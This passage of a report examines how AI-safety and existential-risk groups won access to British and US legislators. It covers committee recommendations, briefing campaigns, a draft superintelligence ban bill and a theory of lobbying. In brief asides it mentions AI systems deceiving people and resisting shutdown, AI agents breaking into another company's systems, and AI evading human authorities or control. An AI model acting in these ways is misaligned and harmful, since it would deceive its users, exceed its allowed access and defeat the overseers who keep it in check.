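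| Long-term spending | Ord and CLTR: change the Treasury's discount rate | Criticised the rate, asked for a spending target | Agreed with the principle of investing, set no target |
| Biosecurity | Ord and CLTR: a liaison officer and compulsory screening of DNA orders | Renew the Biological Security Strategy and publish a plan for carrying it out | Agreed to renew the strategy |
| International action | CSER: arms control for military AI; Ord and CLTR: a treaty on risks to humanity's future | Say which agreements Britain wants; help set up global disease surveillance | Accepted |
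| AI | Ord and CLTR: more expertise in government, and no AI in the control of nuclear weapons | No recommendation | Nothing to answer |

The proposal for a chief risk officer is the closest match between *Future Proof* and the committee's recommendations. But the committee's argument for the new office cites other people, including Letwin, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, and the chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association. Letwin had endorsed *Future Proof*, but he had also written his own book about a national disaster. Many companies already had chief risk officers, so the committee could easily have found the idea elsewhere. Ord and CLTR may still have helped to persuade members in private, which the citations would not show.

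The committee also changed the design. Ord and his co-authors wanted one body to supervise departments and another to audit the results, so that the supervisors would not audit their own work. The committee gave both jobs to the chief risk officer's office, which would set standards for government and check whether departments met them, and put it outside the civil service. The government replied that a new office might weaken departments' responsibility for the risks they manage. In December 2022 it instead announced a head of resilience, a Cabinet Office post without the independence the committee wanted.

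The reply also makes it harder to credit any outside group. The government said it had already identified many of the improvements through its own reviews of the pandemic and reports from other bodies. Ministers have an interest in saying this, but it was partly true. The committee had asked for a cabinet committee on threats and hazards to replace one that the government suspended in July 2019, and ministers had set one up by the time they replied. This was one of the recommendations that the government most clearly accepted, but neither Ord nor CSER had asked for it in their evidence.

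Many people could claim credit for the government's decision to look five years ahead instead of two in the National Security Risk Assessment. Founders Pledge credits CLTR with helping to persuade the government, but the Lords committee had publicly recommended the same change, the government had asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for a review, and several hundred people inside and outside government had contributed views. CLTR may well have been among the most useful contributors, but nobody could tell from the decision alone.

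CSER's three connections on the committee did not get it special treatment either. The centre had offered its own way of classifying risks, but the committee told the government to use a scheme by Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher who had testified at the same session as Millett. Renn's scheme sorts risks by the kind of response they need, which suits people writing emergency plans. CSER's was designed to help researchers understand how a global catastrophe could happen.

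None of the committee's 59 conclusions and recommendations mentions AI or human extinction. Its members had heard evidence on AI, and Ord had told them he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI the largest source of the danger. They mostly took up the ideas that would also help with floods, power cuts and ordinary pandemics, which made sense for a committee whose job was to consider "disruptive national hazards". The researchers therefore had more success as experts on how governments manage risk than as experts on existential risk.

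One of CLTR's smaller proposals did better, although the committee did not recommend it. *Future Proof* asked the government to establish a Biosecurity Leadership Council to connect scientists with security officials, and the renewed Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. The matching name makes coincidence less likely, though Britain already had a leadership council for synthetic biology that officials could have copied. The proposal was cheap, needed no new law and gave ministers something to announce.

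The committee could not press the government on the rest because, as UK Parliament records, it ceased to exist when it published its report. The Lords did not debate the report until January 2023, more than a year later. A permanent select committee can call ministers back to ask what they have done, but members of a temporary one have to pursue the matter individually. The researchers who had given evidence also had to find new officials to talk to.

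### Invitations to the US Senate

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held a series of private meetings called AI Insight Forums. The forum on 6 December covered risk and "doomsday scenarios", the closest the Senate had come to choosing existential risk as a subject. Seven of the seventeen guests came from companies or investment firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics, and five came from universities. The other five represented non-profit organisations, including a trade union federation and a technology think tank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the only small research group there devoted to existential risk.

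MIRI had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for about twenty years, so it was an obvious choice if the senators wanted someone from such a group. But they could have heard that AI might be catastrophic without inviting MIRI, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the world's most respected computer scientists, also attended and had both signed public warnings. A small group's concerns can therefore reach legislators through better-known people, which helps the cause but does little for the group's own access. The following May, the four senators published a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most decisions about risk to other committees.

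Former employees can describe what happened inside a company, an advantage that research groups and professors cannot easily match. None of the seventeen guests in December 2023 was there in that role. In September 2024, however, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on "insiders' perspectives" on AI. Three of the four witnesses had worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta, and the fourth, Helen Toner, had sat on OpenAI's board. Two of the four held university posts, but none represented a small research group devoted to existential risk.

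These are only two events, and senators chose the second set of witnesses because they were insiders. Still, the events suggest that British committees and the US Senate were looking for different expertise. The Lords inquiry was about how government plans for disasters, a subject that academics knew well and few companies had special knowledge of. The senators wanted to know what a handful of companies were building, and those companies and their former staff knew more about that than anyone else.

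### Food after a sudden cooling

The risk of a sudden fall in temperature has far fewer influential witnesses. A very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid could block enough sunlight to cool the Earth for years, much like a nuclear winter. Harvests would fail in many countries at once, so importing food would help little. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, cooled the following northern summer enough to ruin crops in Europe and North America. It was much smaller than the largest eruptions in the geological record.

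The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit founded in 2017, studies how people could eat in such a world. Its researchers look at foods that need little sunlight or can grow in the cold, such as seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A government could pay for a trial factory, test crops that tolerate cold, or write a plan for converting paper mills to make sugar. These proposals are fairly precise, and some would cost little, but advocates of the work say they have seen no government grants for it.

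Nobody seems to have checked every country's grants, and a group can have access without funding, since officials can meet it and find its ideas interesting but have no programme that could pay for them. Responsibility is also hard to assign. An agriculture ministry is responsible for harvests, a defence ministry for nuclear weapons and a geological survey for monitoring volcanoes, so officials in each can reasonably expect another body to deal with food after a nuclear winter. The cooling also lacks advocates as prominent as Rees, and no large company has plans that would force legislators to ask about it.

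The Lords committee heard a little about the subject. Ord asked for better research on how large eruptions and asteroids would affect the climate, but did not say how much it would cost. The committee's case study on volcanoes was about Eyjafjallajökull, the Icelandic eruption that grounded flights across Europe in 2010. Ord pointed out that Britain added volcanic ash to its National Risk Assessment only in 2012, after that eruption and another in 2011, despite good evidence of a similar danger from the 1700s. Advocates of food resilience have no such recent example and have to rely on an eruption from 1815.

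## How do groups without contacts get meetings with legislators?

Two campaigns about AI, one in Washington in 2023 and one in London in 2024, both got dozens of meetings, largely by asking strangers for them. Neither began with connections like those CSER had to three members of the Lords committee on extreme risks before the inquiry started.

### Fifty to seventy meetings in Washington

Akash Wasil worked on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, and had little experience of politics outside university. In the spring of 2023 he was helping CAIS respond to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had asked for comments on how to hold AI developers to account. He was working on a licensing system for the most powerful AI and wondered what people in Congress would think of it. *Speaking to Congressional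 staffers about AI risk*, an interview by Akash and hath, describes what Wasil did next.

Wasil first consulted between ten and twenty people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Most thought the work sounded important but were unsure about it, several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent figure told him not to go. People worried that a clumsy visitor could do harm, for instance by making staffers think less of the subject. Wasil read books about Congress and rehearsed with policymakers he already knew, so he did have some contacts.

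He then sent a short email to many staffers who handled technology policy. In it he said he was at CAIS, described the organisation in a bullet point or two, and mentioned the comment he was writing for the NTIA. In May and June he had between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff. Bowerman's team, with seven members and Oxford's backing, had held little more than a dozen in about a year.

Wasil doubts he could have done this with another subject. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and busy staffers suddenly needed to understand AI. Many were grateful to have someone explain what a large language model was, or how many companies were building the most advanced ones.

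Wasil met staffers in their congressional offices or on Zoom. He asked whether they had questions about AI or would rather hear about his work, and they usually wanted him to start. He introduced CAIS, said that he worked on threats to global security from advanced AI, outlined his ideas for the NTIA, and stopped for questions. Some staffers asked more about extinction, and others asked about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. From 30 May he could also point to a one-sentence CAIS statement, which he had helped draft, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

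Wasil had expected more people to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Many found the danger plausible and a few were already worried, but most had no plans to work on it and were glad that someone else was. About 10 per cent of the offices (five to seven, if he never visited the same one twice) were thinking of introducing a bill on AI or playing a large part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill advance. Staffers introduced him to two members of Congress.

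He found the kind of ally he was looking for in roughly one meeting in fifteen. A minority of staffers kept sending him questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work with him on proposals, and he thinks most of the trip's value came from them. He later put several of them in touch with the founder of the Center for AI Policy, a new lobbying group. He does not claim that any office adopted his licensing idea, and he had no draft bill to give the many staffers who asked for one.

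Wasil does not say how many people he emailed, so his success rate is unknown. The same number of replies would be a low response rate for 500 emails but a very high one for 100. The people who replied were also probably more interested in AI than those who did not, so their open-mindedness is a poor guide to the rest of Congress.

He also acknowledges that staffers have to be kind to visitors and will not say so when someone has wasted their time or put them off AI safety. A warm reception is therefore weak evidence that a meeting went well. It is stronger evidence if the staffer introduces the visitor to a colleague or sends him a draft for comment, because that takes some effort and might embarrass the staffer if the visitor turns out to be a crank.

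### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI started briefing British legislators in September 2024. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, writes in the post *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group had no insider contacts in Parliament and approached as many people as possible.

By February 2026 she had held over 150 meetings, of which 140 were introductory briefings. Legislators attended 126 of these briefings in person, and the other 14 were with staff alone. Wasil had mostly met junior staff. The difference is partly because British legislators have small offices, often with two to five people, and so have fewer staff to send in their place.

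The sample was 42 per cent MPs (about 59), 35 per cent peers (about 49) and 22 per cent members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures (about 31). It included about one in eleven of all MPs. The devolved legislators can lend their names and speak to the press, but they cannot vote at Westminster, where any British ban on superintelligence would have to pass.

After explaining the danger, García Martínez asked legislators to support a short public statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. It then calls on Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. The statement's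 first sentence draws on the CAIS statement that Wasil had used in Washington. Neither campaign started with powerful contacts, but both could rely on the authority of the CAIS statement's signatories.

When ControlAI first showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had given similar advice about "global catastrophic risk" a few years earlier. ControlAI kept "extinction" in the statement, and more than 100 legislators signed. Wasil was more cautious and mentioned superintelligence only as one item in a longer list of dangers, but he later wished he had said more about it. ControlAI and Wasil both got meetings, though a legislator might find it easier to hear about extinction in private than to sign a statement about it.

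Political party seems to have made little difference to how the meetings went. García Martínez noticed that they varied more with people's backgrounds, such as whether they had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems that require international cooperation, or had a child in the technology industry. Wasil found no trait that predicted sympathy, but he had only four strong sympathisers to compare.

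### From ten supporters to more than a hundred

García Martínez divides the campaign's growth into three phases. Getting the first ten or so supporters was the hardest part. The group had to keep revising its explanation, and the first legislators had to sign before any of their colleagues had. From about ten supporters to 40 or 50, growth was steady and came from giving more briefings. After that, each new supporter took less work because existing supporters introduced colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and MPs were less nervous about joining when they saw people they trusted taking part.

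This account of how support spreads is believable, because a legislator's main risk in signing is looking foolish, and each respected name on the list reduces that risk. But García Martínez does not say when ControlAI won its tenth or fiftieth supporter, and without those dates readers cannot check whether growth sped up.

Her own briefings did not speed up much, if at all. When she published an earlier post in May 2025, about eight months into the campaign, she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers. The next 70 or so took another nine months. She says meetings became easier to get after the first 40 or 50 supporters. This may well be true even though her pace barely changed, since one person with a full diary cannot take every meeting on offer. In that case, any acceleration in the campaign came from her colleagues' work, from a higher share of legislators signing after a briefing, or from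 people who signed without one.

The 140 briefings were given by one adviser, but the 100 supporters come from the whole campaign, so these figures don't show that about 70 per cent of legislators said yes. The totals in ControlAI's impact report, over 200 parliamentarians briefed and more than 110 supporters, both cover the whole campaign. They still give only a rough idea of the share who said yes, since some supporters may have joined through a colleague or a constituent. They also leave out everyone who refused a meeting or never replied. The names on the statement are the most reliable part of the record, because legislators gave them publicly and can object if ControlAI gets them wrong.

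The figures give less evidence of continuing access. If 140 of just over 150 meetings were introductions, García Martínez held only about one follow-up meeting for every dozen legislators she briefed. Some relationships continued in other ways, with legislators introducing her to colleagues, putting questions to ministers, and inviting ControlAI to watch a debate in the House of Lords. She recalls an MP offering to fetch coffee when a short meeting was already running late. She declined because the queue was long, but her colleague accepted. He explained afterwards that people who rush through their talking points look as if they want something and will then leave. Meeting counts don't measure this kind of rapport, which may affect who gets invited back.

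García Martínez also credits two things outside the group's control. AI had started to cause harms that constituents noticed, particularly fake sexual images of real people, and it was improving fast enough to make warnings about the future feel less remote. She does not estimate how much of the growth they explain.

The record of Parliament supports her claim that legislators began to take up the subject themselves. In a speech on 8 January 2026, republished by the website Parallel Parliament (*Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026), a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international ban. These requests are very close to ControlAI's. But the peer had been interested in AI since reading a book about it decades earlier, and had first spoken on the subject in the Lords while in their twenties. ControlAI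 did not create this interest, though it may have helped to turn it into specific requests.

Both campaigns also suggest that meetings were scarce partly because few people asked for them, a reason Bowerman did not consider. Hardly any of the AI governance specialists Wasil consulted had met a congressional staffer, and he thought Washington's cautious culture had slowed new efforts considerably. García Martínez quotes an estimate that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and she would like more advocates. She is an advocate herself, but legislators did lack some very basic information. Many were surprised to learn that no engineer had deliberately programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown, and a group can explain that without a new research programme.

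### Constituents and volunteers

ControlAI's website has a tool for emailing one's legislators. García Martínez says that more people used it as the campaign grew, and that their messages made MPs take more interest. By convention, MPs deal with their own constituents and leave other people's to their colleagues, so a message from a constituent is much harder to ignore than one from a campaign group in London. Constituents' emails cannot explain the briefings with peers, who have no constituents. And because the emails increased at the same time as introductions from colleagues, it is hard to tell which did more to win over the MPs.

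The evidence on constituents' influence is better in the United States. In 2010 the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, surveyed staff about what sways members who are undecided on an issue. Nearly half said a visit from constituents would have a lot of influence, while fewer than one in ten said so of a visit from a lobbyist. Personal emails also rated above lobbyists' visits, but almost no staff thought identical form emails had a lot of influence. An email tool therefore probably works best when people rewrite the message in their own words.

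These answers have the same weakness as the kind words Wasil heard. A staffer is unlikely to say in a survey that lobbyists matter more to the boss than voters do. An experiment by the political scientists Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole avoids this problem. When the Michigan legislature was considering a bill against bullying in schools, they randomly selected legislators whose constituents would be asked to phone them. They estimated that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, which is a large effect for a few phone calls. However, state legislators hear from fewer people than MPs or members of Congress do, and it is easier to vote against bullying than to ban a technology that the government hopes will make the country richer.

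People can also ask to meet their own MP. Most MPs hold regular surgeries where constituents can raise a problem face to face, so a volunteer needs no contacts to get a meeting. This suits PauseAI, a campaign group that relies heavily on volunteers and wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international promises on AI safety. One of them was Des Browne, who had sat on the Lords committee on extreme risks.

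PauseAI also helped with a debate in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs discuss a subject without voting on it. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, secured the debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). In his opening speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025), he thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for their help in preparing. García Martínez mentions that month's debates as a sign that ControlAI's message was spreading, which may be right, but PauseAI had helped to prepare at least one of them.

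Being thanked in a speech is modest evidence of influence, but it is more convincing than most of what groups publish about themselves because it comes from the politician. It also shows a kind of access that does not appear in counts of briefings. An MP who has a small staff and is due to open a debate needs facts and arguments by a certain date, and volunteers who can supply them are useful even without money or a famous university behind them.

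### The superintelligence bill

García Martínez recalls a legislator who interrupted her to ask what they could do about the danger, since going home "very aware" would not help. By 2026 ControlAI had an answer for at least one MP, Alex Sobel, the Labour member for Leeds Central and Headingley. He had already argued for regulation in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025), an article for a Labour website. He then worked with the group on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). More than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

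Amending a government bill is a sensible approach for a small group, since the government will normally make sure the bill passes. But ministers can tell their own MPs to vote an amendment down. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

ControlAI also drafted a bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also create powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone might use to build superintelligence, and move Britain towards negotiating an international ban.

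The draft bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get around the human authorities or make them ineffective. This definition avoids a technical measure that might soon be out of date. But a developer may not know whether a system has this ability until after building it, so much of the bill's practical effect would depend on how the government used its powers over precursors.

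ControlAI published the text of the bill on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced the bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and Sobel cited the attack to argue for the bill in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He admitted that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but said it would make the government face the problem.

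On 11 September ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency the following year. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Serving ministers have to support government policy or resign, so former ministers were about the most senior politicians the group could hope to sign up.

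Sobel had said that over 125 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign. The letter had a little more than half as many signatures, but the rest did not necessarily oppose a ban. ControlAI may have had only a few days to collect names, and some supporters sit in devolved legislatures. Still, the campaign's original statement asked for binding regulation, a much smaller request than a ban, so those who signed it had not agreed to a ban.

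The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already written in a December 2025 answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ministers refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that on the day Sobel introduced it they were also "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. If one of those measures becomes law, it will be reasonable to give some of the credit to ControlAI and some to the summer's attacks.

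Sobel's bill, like Lord Bird's bill for future generations, counts as only modest uptake. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* attributes the usual failure of such bills to a lack of parliamentary time. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule do especially badly. Each session, a few MPs win a ballot that gives their bills priority on the Fridays set aside for such debates, so Sobel's bill had to wait behind theirs.

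Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 bills. The Commons can debate bills from 9.30 until 2.30 on these Fridays, and a single contested bill can take up most of that time. The first bill on the list would require planning permission to turn a home into a second home. ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026) reports that this bill stalled too, and that its sponsor, the Liberal Democrat Andrew George, blamed ministers.

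When the time for debate runs out, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills. A bill can still get its second reading at this point, but only if nobody calls out "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) records a typical case, in which MPs objected to four bills in a row and the sponsors had to accept new dates. The new date for one of the four, a climate bill, was more than ten months away.

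Eleven other bills were ahead of Sobel's, and the government had publicly refused to support it. It could have got through only if no MP objected, and the government whip normally objects to bills that ministers don't want, so it almost certainly made no progress that day.

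## What do officials want from a proposal, and does a weak one cost later access?

ControlAI had a finished bill to give Alex Sobel in 2026. When Akash Wasil visited Washington three years earlier, staffers kept asking him for draft legislation, but he had only a comment of more than 20 pages, written for a federal agency. In the interview by Akash and hath, he says he would have made the comment much shorter. He would also have brought a short draft bill, because people seemed to take visitors more seriously if they had one. Halfway through the trip he began handing out a printed page that explained who he worked for and summarised his ideas, and he wished he had started sooner.

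The page helps a staffer who has another meeting in ten minutes and must later tell a colleague what the visitor wanted. The bill shows that somebody has worked out how the idea would work, and the office can edit it instead of starting from scratch. A commenter on the interview, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, said more bluntly that staffers get annoyed with people who bring them an unfamiliar problem and expect them to solve it. According to the commenter, staffers want finished text that they can rewrite or throw away.

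The British parliamentarian who asked "what can I do about it?" needed to hear what a single legislator can do. García Martínez points out that a lone legislator cannot steer the development of superintelligence, which makes it a much more discouraging subject than a poor local bus service. She now mentions earlier in the conversation that a legislator can put a question to a minister, sign a statement or back an amendment.

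She also advises groups to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal they could give up. For example, a group that wants a price on carbon may prefer a tax to tradable permits. If it thinks either would work, it can let the official choose and hold firm on something more important.

### Lobbying as unpaid staff work

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a theory that could explain why legislators ask for drafts. It suggests that lobbyists are mostly giving free help to legislators who already agree with them. That would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with these allies, which would be a strange way to change minds or buy votes. Legislators care about more issues than their staff have time for, and a lobbyist who specialises in one issue can analyse a policy, write a speech or find out who will oppose a bill much faster than the office could.

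A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month for legislation. The legislator cares a little about AI, so the staff spend 10 hours on it and 90 on everything else. If A is the hours of work on AI and O is the hours on other issues, the office's budget constraint is:

A + O = 100

Now suppose a group writes a speech on AI that the legislator had already decided to give, saving the staff ten hours. The constraint becomes A + O = 110. If the legislator still wants a tenth of the work to be on AI, the office ends up with 11 hours on AI and 99 on everything else. The group's ten hours of help add only one hour of work on AI, because the staff spend the other nine on other issues, perhaps farm subsidies.

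A legislator who is keener on AI, and whose staff already spend 40 of their 100 hours on it, would end up with 44 hours on AI and 66 on other issues. The same speech would gain the group four hours instead of one. This is why Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to give the most help to their strongest allies.

They think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, where the office has to contribute some work of its own to benefit from the help. A lobbyist can draft an amendment, but only a legislator can propose it, and a staffer has to understand it well enough to answer questions. Suppose the group adds one hour for every hour the staff put in. An hour of work on AI now costs the office only half an hour, and the constraint is:

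A/2 + O = 100

If the first legislator's staff still spend 10 of their own hours on AI, the office gets 20 hours of AI work and keeps its 90 hours for other issues. The group has again given 10 hours, but this time all 10 add to the work on AI. The offer might also lead the legislator to move five more staff hours to AI. AI would then get 30 hours, and other issues would fall to 85.

Hall and Deardorff's theory is encouraging for small research groups. They predict that legislators will meet with like-minded groups that have no votes or campaign money to offer, because these groups can still save them work. They note that congressional offices regularly call on such think tanks to testify, and sometimes seek them out.

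However, a matching grant gives nothing to an office that spends no time on the subject. Hall and Deardorff therefore expect lobbyists to approach uncommitted legislators rarely, but in 2023 hardly anyone in Congress had a settled view on AI. Wasil and ControlAI had to look for allies before they could help any. A draft bill is still useful then, since the staffers who ask for a copy are probably the ones worth seeing again. The theory is also limited as evidence, because Hall and Deardorff built it to fit what political scientists had already observed in Congress and left most of its predictions for others to test.

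### Five degrees of precision

How finished a proposal should be depends on who receives it. The table shows ways to present the worry that a company could build dangerous AI before the government notices, from a bare warning to the text of a law. The threshold of 100 chips comes from a model bill by the Center for AI Policy, and the rest is invented.

| Degree | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
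| Danger | A company might be building AI that nobody can control, without the government knowing | A legislator making a speech or questioning a minister |
| General response | The government should know who has large amounts of computing power | A minister commissioning work, or a committee choosing an inquiry |
| Type of rule | Sellers of specialised AI chips should report large sales | Civil servants or committee staffers comparing options |
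| Rule with agency and threshold | Wholesalers that sell at least 100 such chips in a quarter must tell the Commerce Department who bought them | Agency officials planning the work, and budget officials estimating its cost |
| Bill text | "A wholesaler that sells 100 or more covered chips in a calendar quarter shall, within 30 days, report each buyer to the Secretary" | A staffer whose boss wants to introduce a bill, and the lawyers who check it |

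Almost nobody will object to the first two rows, which may be why officials agreed so readily with Bowerman that new technologies were dangerous. People start to object when a proposal gives someone a duty. The Commerce Department may not want the job, and wholesalers will ask why the threshold isn't 1,000. Writing the bill exposes further problems. A wholesaler could split into two companies that sell 99 chips each, so the bill has to treat companies with the same owner as one.

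Wasil called a policy concrete if it was close to the text of a bill, an executive order or a treaty. By that standard, a list of ideas such as licensing and better information security is still general, even if specialists find it specific. He thought researchers avoided this work partly because in a paper they can recommend something and then list five reasons for doubt, whereas in a bill they have to specify what will happen. Many researchers also find it dull to work out which agency should do what. Another commenter on the interview knew of someone who was gaining influence in the US government on AI safety but left to do research, because specialists in AI governance had hardly anything for officials to do. The account is second-hand, but it matches the shortage Bowerman had described nine years earlier.

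Extra precision in a proposal is only sometimes useful. In Britain, government lawyers draft government bills, so a civil servant may get more from a clear explanation of the threshold than from an outsider's clauses. In Congress the wording matters sooner, because it affects which committee receives the bill. Congress has no committee for AI, and a bill that goes to two committees can die in either. Drafters benefit from knowing this before they start, and from having a member of the right committee who will ask for time to discuss the bill.

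### What research on evidence use shows

Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators*, looked for studies of what helps policymakers use evidence and what stops them. They found 145, according to *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange*, which summarises the results for health policy. Good access to research came up as a help in 63 of the studies, and close collaboration between researchers and policymakers in 49. Clear and relevant findings were also among the most common factors that helped.

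This fits what Wasil learned about short documents, but the figures only count how many studies reported each factor and don't measure how much difference each one made. Access to research might come up so often because it matters a great deal, or because everyone can easily agree on it.

In *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy* (2019), Oliver and Cairney reviewed 86 publications on how academics and policymakers should work together and condensed the advice into eight tips, such as doing good research, writing readably and building relationships. Most of the publications were blogs, letters and editorials, and some repeated each other's exact words. Oliver and Cairney found few tests of whether any of the advice works. It mostly comes from people who think they have influenced policy, so readers seldom hear from those who did the same things and failed.

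Some of the advice is also contradictory. Academics are advised to make simple, definite statements but also convey complexity, and either to recommend policies or to stay neutral to protect their reputation for independence. Oliver and Cairney say the advice has been very consistent for 80 years, though the oldest piece in their collection dates from 1971. In a blog post for LSE (2019), they worry that each generation of scientists may have to relearn the same lessons.

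They cite a finding that policymakers often prefer a candid judgement from someone they trust over new research. If so, a group that already has a good relationship with an official may gain little from making its report longer.

CSER's own advice to researchers is better than most of this literature because it describes actual cases. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024) draw on six cases to recommend short, concrete proposals that an official can act on, delivered at the right moment and in terms that suit the official's aims. They think one MP who puts effort into a cause is worth far more than several who would merely vote for it. They also say that a group asking for money should name something that could receive less. That last suggestion might have helped Bowerman's team, whose research proposals officials turned down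 because of the cost.

When CSER researchers advised the Cabinet Office, they followed a script so they would not leave out important points. Before a conference on the Biological Weapons Convention, they asked a specialist what the negotiators could realistically achieve, held a workshop with the people involved, and wrote different versions of their report for different readers. They also worked with the World Health Organization to design a system for spotting new technologies that might affect health, and co-wrote two publications with it.

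All six cases are ones that CSER considers successful, so they cannot show which steps made the difference. The chapter is based on *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a 2021 report by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes. They built the cases from interviews with six of the centre's own experts and one go-between who connects scientists with officials. They interviewed one policymaker, but for other parts of the report. They define success so broadly that gaining new skills can count as policy impact, and one of the six cases is Lord Bird's bill, which never became law.

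Rios Rojas and colleagues tell researchers they don't need to understand the stages of policymaking before offering advice, because officials will usually handle the process. But one of the eight tips Oliver and Cairney collected is to understand the process first. Either may be right, depending on the official. A civil servant who has asked for an expert opinion will know what to do with it, but a congressional staffer who has never heard of the problem probably won't.

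### A group built around a model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to give Congress the text that Wasil had lacked. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. According to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, the group had met more than 50 staffers by the time it was drafting its bill. CAIP published the first version in April 2024. Most of what follows comes from a May 2025 appeal for donations by its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, who had good reason to describe its work favourably.

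The bill, called the Responsible AI Act, would require private audits of the most advanced general-purpose AI. A small new government office, with special powers to recruit technical experts, would check the audits and could block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. Companies that jointly caused a catastrophe would share legal liability, and groups of people that had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage could sue. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report large sales of AI chips. The government could also act immediately against AI that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. In April 2025 CAIP revised the bill to make it more attractive to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

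CAIP held 406 meetings with Congress in just under two years. Green-Lowe says it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings is only a little more than 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members, so he must mean a fairly small group of important staffers. Even so, CAIP seems to have had continuing access. Senior staffers and committee lawyers asked it for advice, and several offices invited it to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills, to which it responded with fifteen suggestions.

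Congressional offices also wanted more from CAIP than text. One of their most common questions was what some other group thought of the policy, because most offices support a bill only if they think it has a good chance of passing. They also asked which part of the public CAIP represented. CAIP tried to answer both questions by talking to industry and other campaigners, and by bringing 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the dangers of AI.

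Uptake was much more limited. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe does not name the offices because that would break Washington's unwritten rules, so outsiders cannot check how important the edits were. He also does not claim that anyone introduced the model bill. He blames a historically unproductive Congress, which is a fair explanation for the bills that failed, but members can introduce bills even when Congress passes very few.

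Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests another explanation. An office that is already writing an AI bill can use an expert's edits straight away. To introduce CAIP's much larger model bill, a legislator would have had to make AI safety one of their main priorities. That bill may still have helped CAIP suggest good edits, since its staff had spent months on similar problems.

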